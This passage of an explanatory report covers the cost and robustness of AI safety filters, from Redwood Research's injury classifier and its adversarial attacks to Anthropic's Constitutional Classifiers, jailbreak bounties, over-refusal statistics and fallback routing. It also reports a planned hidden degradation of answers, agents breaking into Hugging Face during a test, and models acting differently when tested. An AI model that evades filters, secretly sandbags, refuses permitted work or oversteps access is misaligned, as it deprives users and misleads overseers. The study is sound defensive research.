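|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.174% | 49.3% | 25.5% | 2 |
| + handwritten attacks | 0.208% | 49.6% | 27.0% | 3 |
| + paraphrased attacks | 0.174% | 49.2% | 27.8% | 2 |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 0.18% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 2 |

The confidence intervals around the preference rates were about 0.7 percentage points either way, so all four versions passed the 48% test again.

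The rule fixes the required quality and accepts whatever level of safety results. It also protects quality by using the lower end of the confidence interval, so having fewer raters can force the developer to loosen the filter. Suppose the estimated preference rate at some threshold is 49%. With an interval of 0.7 points either way, the lower end is 48.3% and the threshold is allowed. With fewer raters, the interval might be 1.5 points either way. The lower end would then be 47.5%, and the threshold would not be allowed.

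A developer mainly concerned about a catastrophe could reverse the rule by choosing the loosest threshold at which the upper bound on harmful outputs is acceptable, then deciding whether the output quality is still good enough for release. Redwood's data could not have supported a very low upper bound. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one output in a million is injurious takes about three million outputs with no injuries, and the researchers had about 100,000.

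### Why strictness cost so little

A filter can block a quarter of harmless text and barely affect the preference rate, partly because of how the comparison works. Redwood Research pointed out in a 2021 description of the project that when the filter would have accepted the unfiltered sentence anyway, both sentences come from the same pool and each is equally likely to win. Only comparisons in which the filter would have rejected the unfiltered sentence can lower the rate.

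The final filter blocked about 26% of all the generator's sentences, including the injurious ones. If the other 74% of comparisons split evenly, an overall rate of 49.4% means the replacements won about 48% of the time against sentences the filter would have blocked. The generator could nearly always write another sentence that raters liked about as much.

Refusing instead of resampling would have lowered output quality far more. If the system had refused after the first blocked sentence, and each refusal had counted as a loss, the preference rate would have been about 37%. To stay at 48%, such a system could refuse at most 4% of the time. Since 2.4% of the generator's sentences were injurious, it could block only about 1.6% of the harmless ones, compared with the 25% that resampling allowed. A chat system that refuses whenever its filter blocks an answer faces the same limit.

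Resampling also helps less when few answers are acceptable. In Filan's interview, Ziegler agreed that a story can continue in many equally good ways, while a player has to choose moves carefully to win a game of Go. He expected a filter this strict to noticeably reduce quality on tasks like Go, or even on a story that had to reach a particular ending. He also suggested that judging one sentence at a time may have made the test easier than judging a whole story would have.

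The choice of prompts made the test easier too. In 2021, Redwood Research estimated that fewer than 1% of random fan fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury. An average over such prompts mostly measures how well the filter does on easy cases. If fight scenes made up 1% of prompts and the filter ruined every continuation of them, the preference rate would fall by only half a percentage point. Redwood considered testing on excerpts that were followed by an injury in the original stories, which would have been a much harder test of quality.

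The paper lists 13 prompts that got no continuation at all under the final filter, most of which describe violence, illness or death. Prompts that earlier versions blocked completely include a recipe for a magic potion, an encyclopedia-style passage about eye colour and an explanation of irregular heartbeats. Losing these hardly matters to a fan fiction site, but a medical writer would find the filter useless, and an average over fan fiction would not show this.

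### How many injuries got through

To count misses, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new examples without selecting for injury. Two people labelled each one, and a third decided when they disagreed. They found 2,447 injuries, or 2.4% of the examples, and the final filter missed two of them. That is a false negative rate of about 0.08%. Multiplying it by the 2.4% gives the share of the generator's sentences that were injurious and still passed:

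0.08% × 2.4% ≈ 0.002%

Filtering therefore cut injuries by a factor of more than 1,000. Nearly all of that reduction came from the strict threshold, since the version with no adversarial training also missed only two injuries. The researchers also found no noticeable difference between the four versions on ordinary text at looser thresholds, where misses were more common.

Two misses are too few for a precise estimate and are consistent with a false negative rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. At the central estimate, a service producing 100 million sentences would still let through about 2,000 injuries.

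The two injuries the final filter missed were mild and ambiguous. In one, a character says another "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which might mean he was ill or only drunk. In the other, a mention of someone's past life implies that the person once died.

The 0.002% is also not quite the failure rate of the whole system, because resampling after each blocked sentence gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Suppose 90% of the continuations of a prompt are injurious, the filter misses one injury in 1,000, and, because the scene is violent, it accepts only 10% of the harmless continuations. Each attempt then has a 0.09% chance of producing an injury that passes and a 1% chance of producing a harmless sentence that passes. About 8% of the sentences that pass are therefore injurious, even though the filter catches 99.9% of injuries. A system that refused after one blocked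 attempt would produce an injury for this prompt only 0.09% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each accepted example by one divided by the estimated share of continuations that the filter accepts for its prompt. If the filter accepts one in ten continuations for a prompt, each accepted example from that prompt counts ten times. The corrected failure rate was 0.0022% for the final filter and 0.0030% for the version without adversarial training, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. They warned that the true rates could be substantially higher, because a test with so few misses could easily have failed to include one with a large weight.

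A developer could reduce this risk by making the filter stricter each time it rejects a continuation. Redwood Research raised the idea in 2021, reasoning that a filter that has rejected 99 continuations may be unusually likely to be wrong when it accepts the hundredth. This would lower quality mainly on violent prompts, where the extra caution is most useful.

### Attacking the filter

The researchers then measured how long contractors took to get an injury past the filter. The table gives average times, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, for the version trained only on ordinary examples and for the final version.

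| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

For attacks with the tool, each version of the filter used the threshold chosen by the quality rule, 0.174% before and 0.18% after, so the doubling wasn't simply the result of a stricter final filter. The researchers rescaled the score shown to contractors so that the target still appeared as 5%. Ziegler and colleagues don't separately state which threshold applied to attacks without the tool.

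They also randomised which version each contractor attacked on a given day, without telling them which. The final filter resisted most attacks written for earlier versions, but attacks written for the final filter worked nearly as well on those versions. The final filter's remaining weaknesses therefore seem to be mostly old ones that training had failed to remove.

One recorded attack suggests that a stricter threshold can add little protection against someone who is already editing the text. A member of the team started from a sentence about searching through a hundred bodies, which the second version of the filter scored at 67%. After 19 minutes of replacing words, the score was 0.6%, already far below the 5% threshold used in training. Four minutes later it was 0.2%, just below that version's strict threshold, and the sentence still mentioned a hundred rotting bodies. The strict threshold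 was about 24 times stricter than the one used in training, and getting below it took the attacker roughly four extra minutes. The researchers chose this single example for illustration, so it can't establish a typical figure.

The attack times also depend on what counted as an injury. Because of a miscommunication, the people who checked the attacks could not answer "unsure", and they accepted many borderline cases as injuries. Finding a clear injury would probably have taken the contractors longer than the times in the table.

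Severity seemed to fall with training. One researcher rated ten attacks on each version from 1 to 10, without knowing which version each had targeted, and those on the later versions were somewhat milder. The worst of the ten against the first version revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst against the final version implied that a character's father had died before the scene began. Ten attacks per version and one rater are weak evidence, and a more determined search soon produced something much worse.

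### A margin in score is not a margin in severity

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* withdrew the optimistic tone of the first announcement. The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, but they "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated flagrant failures. They regretted giving a misleading impression and added a note to the original post. Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

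The clearest evidence was a new attack, which a member of the team wrote in about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool. In the passage, a man enjoys some flowers with his love, and then "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The filter gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below all four thresholds. The paper itself includes a similar attack, in which a character's heart explodes, that took a researcher about an hour.

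The filter's score estimates how likely a sentence is to contain an injury, not how bad the injury is, so a sentence that scores half the threshold is not necessarily half as harmful. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.18% created a wide margin in score and caught far more of the injuries in ordinary text, but it did not guarantee that any injuries still getting through would be mild. The implied death of a father and the man's exploding eyes both scored below 0.18%.

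Suppose the implied death rates 20 on a scale of severity and the harm threshold is 70. The observed margin after the contractors' attacks is then 50 points. If the exploding eyes rate 90, the search gap is at least 70 points, so the margin was too small.

A stricter threshold would not easily have fixed this. Blocking this passage would have required a threshold of 0.10% or less, and the threshold was already the lowest the quality rule allowed. Even if the researchers had accepted the loss of quality, an attacker could have kept replacing words.

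A developer also can't read the score as a probability. In 2021, Redwood Research described an early version of the filter as extremely uncalibrated, with a score of 10% corresponding to a much lower actual chance of injury. On ordinary text, scores that are too high make the filter more cautious than it appears. But scores can be too low on text that someone has edited to lower them, and a passage in which a character certainly dies can score 0.10%.

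The attack overstates the danger in one respect, because the researcher wrote the continuation as well as the prompt, and the generator might never have produced that sentence. The attack therefore shows a failure of the filter, but not necessarily of the whole system. Whether that failure belongs in the true worst case depends on the threat model. If the attacker can choose only the prompt, the relevant failures are sentences that the generator is reasonably likely to write. Ziegler explained to Filan that the team also had in mind a future generator that tries to get harmful text past its own filter. Such a generator could choose unusual sentences on purpose, so testing the filter alone would be the right test.

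Ziegler proposed creating a margin by defining the catastrophe narrowly and drawing a "wider circle" around it in training. For example, a developer could count only vivid descriptions of serious injury as failures but train the filter to block every hint of injury. If the filter then misjudged a borderline case, the result would be mild. Redwood had used the wide definition both to train the filter and to count failures, so it had no such buffer.

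This would be a margin in severity, which protects against small errors of judgement. It is less clear that it would have stopped the passage about exploding eyes. The filter's training covered every kind of injury, so that passage was far from borderline, and the filter still let it through. Widening what the filter covers helps only if most of its mistakes are on borderline cases.

### Why the training fell short

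Redwood Research offered several explanations, which it called informed speculation. The first was that the training attacks were too mild. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they naturally wrote injuries that barely qualified, and the filter had few flagrant failures to learn from in training. The team thought that paying contractors for the severity of what they found would have worked better.

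They had also updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. Contractors found simple tactics that worked and used them repeatedly. If the filter had been updated in many small rounds, it might have learned to resist each tactic, and the contractors would have had to find others.

A third problem was that the models were too small for the filter to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50%, it classed more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although contractors had labelled 79% of the similar attacks in the training data as injurious. A reader of the follow-up reported that GPT-3, a far larger model, recognised the exploding eyes when prompted to go through the text step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because they had built the attack against their own filter. A fair comparison would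 have required attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Word-by-word replacement leaves odd phrasing, which a filter can learn to flag without getting better at detecting injuries. This would explain why attacks with the familiar tool became harder while the failure rate on ordinary text stayed the same. It would also mean that the doubled attack time overstates the protection against attackers using other methods.

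### Whether doubling the attack time was progress

When Redwood first announced the results, a reader questioned whether the project had worked. The filter had cut random failures by about three orders of magnitude, which the reader had always expected, but adversarial training had only doubled the time needed for an attack. Several doublings might eventually make a system safe, but the first is probably the easiest. The reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unassisted person could not find a failure, and concluded that these techniques had not substantially increased robustness.

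The researchers admitted they had hoped for more but defended the result as real progress. They guessed, without testing it, that an unassisted person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure in the final filter, while almost anyone can easily break an ordinary machine learning model. They also thought that they had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that larger models would learn much more from each example.

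Redwood Research had estimated that the tool made attackers about ten times as fast, but the later measurements in the table show that it made them only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast for mild injuries. They still expected a much larger speedup for flagrant injuries, because the exploding-eyes passage took several rounds of replacing word after word.

According to the announcement, finding one failure of the original filter by labelling random text would have cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Another reader objected that the comparison was unfair because people deliberately writing attacks without the tool would also easily beat random sampling. This was later confirmed when people without the tool needed 20 minutes to find a failure. Still, two measures of the same filter can differ widely. Ordinary text produced an injury about once in 30,000 outputs,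 while a deliberate attacker needed 13 minutes to produce one.

Whether the doubling matters depends on the attackers in the threat model. At the contractors' rates, it raised the cost of an attack from about $8 to $16, which might discourage someone idly curious. For attackers who will spend 40 hours, the difference between 13 and 26 minutes is irrelevant, and the filter would need between six and seven more doublings to withstand them. The reader's objection is therefore persuasive for serious misuse.

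The failure doesn't show that adversarial training can't work because, as Redwood Research argued, poor choices in the training could explain it. The team did conclude that nobody should expect robustness on a hard task while making many mistakes. They didn't attempt the further rounds that would have shown whether a second doubling takes more effort than the first. Instead, they moved to simpler tasks in which a program can recognise every failure, so that they could run such experiments much faster.

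## What safety margins cost in deployed AI systems

Unlike Redwood's story generator, a chat assistant can rarely replace a blocked answer with an equally good one. When its filter blocks a request, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Running the filter also takes computing power and can delay the answer. Some developers withhold whole features, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw.

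Developers can measure refusals by counting the share of real traffic that the filter blocks, but this figure includes correct refusals, because nobody has checked every request. They can also send the system a prepared set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which gives a true rate of over-refusal, but only for those questions. When a system switches to a substitute model, the loss in performance depends on how often the switch happens and how much worse the substitute does the same task. Developers usually state the added computation as a percentage of what the unfiltered model uses, and delay as the wait before the first word appears. For a withheld feature, the closest available measure is the difference in test scores between the restricted and unrestricted versions of the model.

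### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of filters for Anthropic's Claude models. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it, so the user doesn't have to wait for the complete answer to be checked. Both filters were trained on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content is allowed or forbidden.

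The first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single method had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours. They describe the effort as "over 3,000" hours because the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417.

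None of the 113 reports met the criterion, although nine answered more than six of the questions when answers needed only half the detail of the unrestricted model's. When answers had to match the unrestricted model's in full, no report answered more than five. One report had seemed to succeed, but only because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the filter, although a real attacker would have benefited from the error.

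This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. Its successor used smaller models, had a much longer list of harmless content, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, a rule similar to Redwood's. In an automated test, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. Running the filters required 23.7% more computation.

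In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the successor raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that this increase was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be close to zero or well above 0.38 points. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

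The two best-known results therefore come from different filters. The one that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks refused 44% of traffic. The other, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, had faced only automated attacks. It also covered a narrower subject, which helped keep refusals low. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

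In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which people attacked a chemical-weapons filter, with eight questions to get past. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, while the other two did not qualify.

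The challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't repair the filters during the week. The result doesn't show that the filter was weaker than the prototype. If both systems yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a test of 4,720 hours would find no universal jailbreak about 28% of the time.

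### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new weaknesses in the earlier design and describes three replacements. The first, an exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The second puts a cheaper screen in front of the exchange classifier, and the third makes that screen cheaper still. The table gives their results, with the cost of the last-generation filter set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half of the full detail on more than five of the eight test questions.

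| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets the system to answer all eight questions at half detail. They had found four universal jailbreaks in the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one in the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system could also have a universal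 jailbreak that its testers missed.

The evidence that the final system is the most robust of the four is also fairly weak. At the last-generation filter's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Some of the protected models, questions and rewards changed between tests.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final system, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for the last-generation filter. Both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. They also compare the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which is more than seven times higher, but the two figures were measured differently. The new rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter scored a month of real traffic without blocking anything, while the 2025 figure was an increase in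 refusals across a small sample of conversations.

The "40x" reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the last generation, the reduction is still about 29-fold. If the last-generation filter added roughly 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 filter did, the final system adds less than 1%.

### How a cheap first screen changes the trade-off

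Most of this saving comes from running the expensive filter on only a small part of the traffic. If c₁ is the cost of the first screen per request, c₂ the cost of the second filter, and e the share of requests that the first passes on, then

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the two-stage filter, the first screen was a language model about a third the size of the second. It passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so the first screen accounted for about 77% of the filter's compute. The final system replaces it with a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes as it generates text. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the probe adds almost no compute and passes on only 5.5% of traffic, the second filter can use 18 times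 as much compute per check as one that checks everything, for the same total.

The first screen can also be much stricter than a filter that works alone, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Out of 10 million requests, the probe would send 550,000 to the second check, and the system would refuse 5,000. If the probe worked alone at the same threshold, it would refuse all 550,000.

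However, the second filter never sees a harmful request that the first screen misses. Suppose the first screen catches 98% of harmful requests and the second filter catches 95% of those it sees. Together they catch 93%, which is less than the second filter would catch alone. The developer can make up the difference by putting some of the savings into a better second filter. The final system also averages the two scores for any request that reaches the second stage. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, and on about 7,000 recorded exchanges the combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Part of this gain may come from wrongly flagging specialists' requests, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

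### What small percentages mean at scale

At 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals, 0.38% means 38,000, and the prototype's 44% would mean 4.4 million. If one request in a million is harmful, there are 10 harmful requests a day. A filter that refuses 0.05% of requests and catches all 10 also blocks 4,990 harmless ones, so 99.8% of its refusals are mistakes.

The case for the stricter setting depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. Suppose the filter catches 90% of them at the looser setting and 95% at the stricter one. These catch rates are invented; the refusal rates are the two given above.

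| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests per day | Extra ones caught by the stricter setting | Extra harmless refusals for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | about 660 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 5 | about 6,600 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 0.5 | about 66,000 |

If a needless refusal wastes two minutes of a user's time, 66,000 of them waste 2,200 hours, a little more than one person works in a year. That loss is easily justified if it prevents an attack with a biological weapon, but hard to justify if it only withholds an answer that the attacker could find in a textbook or that would not have led to an attack anyway.

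The table treats harmful requests as unrelated, but a determined attacker tries again after each refusal. If 20 attempts are independent, at least one gets through 88% of the time at the looser setting and 64% of the time at the stricter one. The stricter setting helps much more against such an attacker if the developer also notices the repeated refusals and closes the account.

### Blocked and rerouted requests in 2026

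Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. When a filter flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable Claude model. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The same question got a normal answer within days.

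Anthropic put the average at fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. Independent testers found higher rates on harder questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

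Anthropic's own measurements of over-refusal are far lower because they leave out the filters. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the next version, gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and then on Claude.ai, where standing instructions tell it how to behave.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: alone | On Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: alone | On Claude.ai |
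|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, they cut the share of harmful requests it handled badly from 5.3% to 0.5%, while making it refuse only about one more harmless request in 300. But Fable 5's 0.59% refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't reflect the effect of the filter, which at launch blocked nearly every biology question before this kind of refusal could matter.

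Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 in cybersecurity because the model is more capable. The filters let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where Anthropic considers the search more useful to attackers. Flagged requests usually go to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as that older model on cybersecurity tasks. General users therefore get almost none of the new model's improvement in this field, except on work the filters allow.

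Vetted users lose less capability to safety filters. Anthropic offers approved individuals and organisations Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters. But at launch, the approval programme for security work did not yet include Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic recommended Opus 5 instead. In a test on known Firefox crashes with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%. Legitimate security researchers who needed to write exploits therefore had to do without much of this ability.

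Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, calls the margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity "temporarily wider". It reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests and has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable. The Russian-language news report *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* (2026) adds that requests for help building advanced language models also fall back to Opus 5. Users can turn off this automatic switch, but the system then blocks the request. Anthropic's help page says that the company also considers signs of an account's trustworthiness, so two people may get different treatment for the same request.

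OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version will review and repair code but will not write a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI plans to give trusted users more through a programme called Daybreak. It describes three layers of protection: training the model to refuse, filters around the model, and analysis of past conversations to find abuse.

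OpenAI's safety overview claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, which means a gain on at least one with no loss on the other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra is more likely to refuse inappropriate cybersecurity requests. A better model can make both kinds of error less often, so greater safety need not mean more refusals. But these comparisons are OpenAI's own, and they don't measure what a security researcher loses when exploit writing is unavailable.

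### What an average hides from specialists

A refusal rate of 0.05% could mean that every user loses one request in 2,000, or that a group responsible for 0.1% of traffic loses half of its requests and everybody else loses none. Biology and cybersecurity filters come closer to the second pattern because they are supposed to react to the subject of a request.

The reported rate of interruptions also depends on whether it counts requests or sessions. If a filter flags 0.05% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions with 100 requests will have at least one interruption, so "fewer than 5% of sessions" and "0.05% of requests" can describe the same filter. An interruption may also be more disruptive in a long session, where an AI agent has to continue the work with a weaker model.

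The Executive Brief names Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, as one of the users who reported unwanted fallbacks, and says the fallbacks could happen on a user's first message. His complaint doesn't show how often this happens. But even if every disease modeller's sessions all failed this way, an average over millions of sessions would barely change.

Improvements can be just as uneven. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its testing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that patients, students and doctors should benefit most, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. If professional research had made up 15% of the earlier fallbacks, the whole reduction could have come from other requests, with every professional research request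 still blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A developer could show this by publishing a separate refusal rate for each profession or subject, along with the substitute's score on the same tasks. Each group would need enough requests for its rate to be reliable. With 1,000 harmless virology questions, a developer could easily distinguish a 2% refusal rate from a 10% one, but a random sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only a handful of these questions, far too few to tell the two rates apart.

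### The argument over wide margins

Anthropic defends the launch of Fable 5 by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, whereas a false alarm is frustrating. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else". The company also argues that harmful and beneficial uses of biology are often hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Sophisticated attackers can use this overlap to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

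Anthropic also argues that holding the model back until the filter was more precise would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. A wide margin let those users have the model while researchers rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. This argument is persuasive as long as the margin narrows later, and the August update suggests that it can. The early release helped biologists less, because they had to wait either way.

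OpenAI's account of a July 2026 security incident gives some support to strict safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test with the usual safeguards off. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes from later testing that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also states that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, which is a reason to keep some margin even when tests find no failures.

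External tests of Fable 5.1 were encouraging but short. The testing company Trajectory Labs attacked the cybersecurity safeguards for about 74 hours. It found no universal jailbreak and could not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic's earlier testers needed 27 hours on average to find each universal jailbreak in one of its weapons filters, and 100 hours to find the only one in another. Finding none in 74 hours is therefore weak evidence of what attackers could find in several hundred.

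A different restriction drew the angriest criticism of Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to lower the quality of answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and wrote that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Other critics feared that the restriction would stop academics from testing the model or doing research in the public interest. Anthropic gave way within about a day, and a change log in its system card for Fable 5 records that a visible fallback replaced the hidden restriction.

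Lambert's objection is strong because secrecy causes harm that refusal rates don't measure. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately worse answer may trust it. Hidden restrictions also make independent tests unreliable, since testers can't tell whether a poor score reflects the model or the restriction. These objections don't apply to visible safety margins. The dangers of helping a rival and of enabling a biological weapon are also much harder to compare than Anthropic's use of similar safeguards for both might suggest.

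The objection to visible margins is that they mainly burden people who work to prevent the same harms. A security team that can't reproduce an attack may take longer to repair the weakness, and a virologist may take longer to develop a vaccine. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it says Fable 5.1 blocks fewer defensive tasks and calls this an important advantage for defenders. A margin also has less benefit if attackers can get the same help from another model, while defenders still face the refusals.

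Vetted access is the main attempt to reduce these losses. A question about viral proteins from a verified laboratory is much less likely to be malicious than the same question from an anonymous account, so the developer can use a looser filter for the laboratory and keep the strict one for everybody else. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers this for biology. Researchers who can't get approval, or are still waiting for it, remain under the strict filter. Someone who steals an approved account, or who has one and misuses it, faces only the looser filter.

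## When real use differs from the test

The methods in the earlier sections all assume that real use will resemble the test. A larger test gives a more precise estimate under test conditions, but no information about conditions it leaves out. If a share w of real use happens under new conditions, then

overall failure rate = (1 − w) × rate under test conditions + w × rate under new conditions

Suppose 5% of real sessions use a tool that the developer never connected during testing. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure limit the failure rate in the other sessions to 0.1%, but the rate in sessions with the new tool is unknown. If all of those sessions failed, the overall rate could be as high as 5.1%, and even three million clean tests without the tool would lower that limit only to 5.0%. The developer has to test with the new tool or keep the share of sessions that use it small.

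In real use, a language model may have different users and tasks, wider access to tools, or longer runs with many interacting agents. It may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### Other users and tasks

A developer can make a test's users and tasks more realistic by building the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, so the researchers can compare each forecast with the outcome.

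They tested this on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, although they had updated the procedure after the model's release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

In 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of banned content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused failures in the past, was right in 7.

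For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each problem would be as common as it was with the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to improve on. Developers most need to know about large changes, and the forecasts were more accurate than the assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

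A developer can measure how much a change in users and tasks matters by running one model on older and newer conversations and comparing the failure rates. Williams and colleagues estimate that, for GPT-5.4, this change alone would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

The errors can be much larger when the conversations are older. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made similar forecasts from WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was roughly a factor of three, but errors in the six categories closest to agents' work were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few huge errors probably account for much of that difference, since a plain average over all 19 categories would otherwise be well above three. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained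 little that resembles an agent's work.

Recent conversations are therefore a better basis for a test, and a developer should report forecasts separately for each kind of task. Even OpenAI's recent sample left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts don't cover those uses. A simulation of one million conversations would also have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

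### Wider access to tools

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that is safe on its own can become dangerous once it can run code, browse the web or make payments. It recommends testing the whole product, including its tools and interface, in conditions close to real use.

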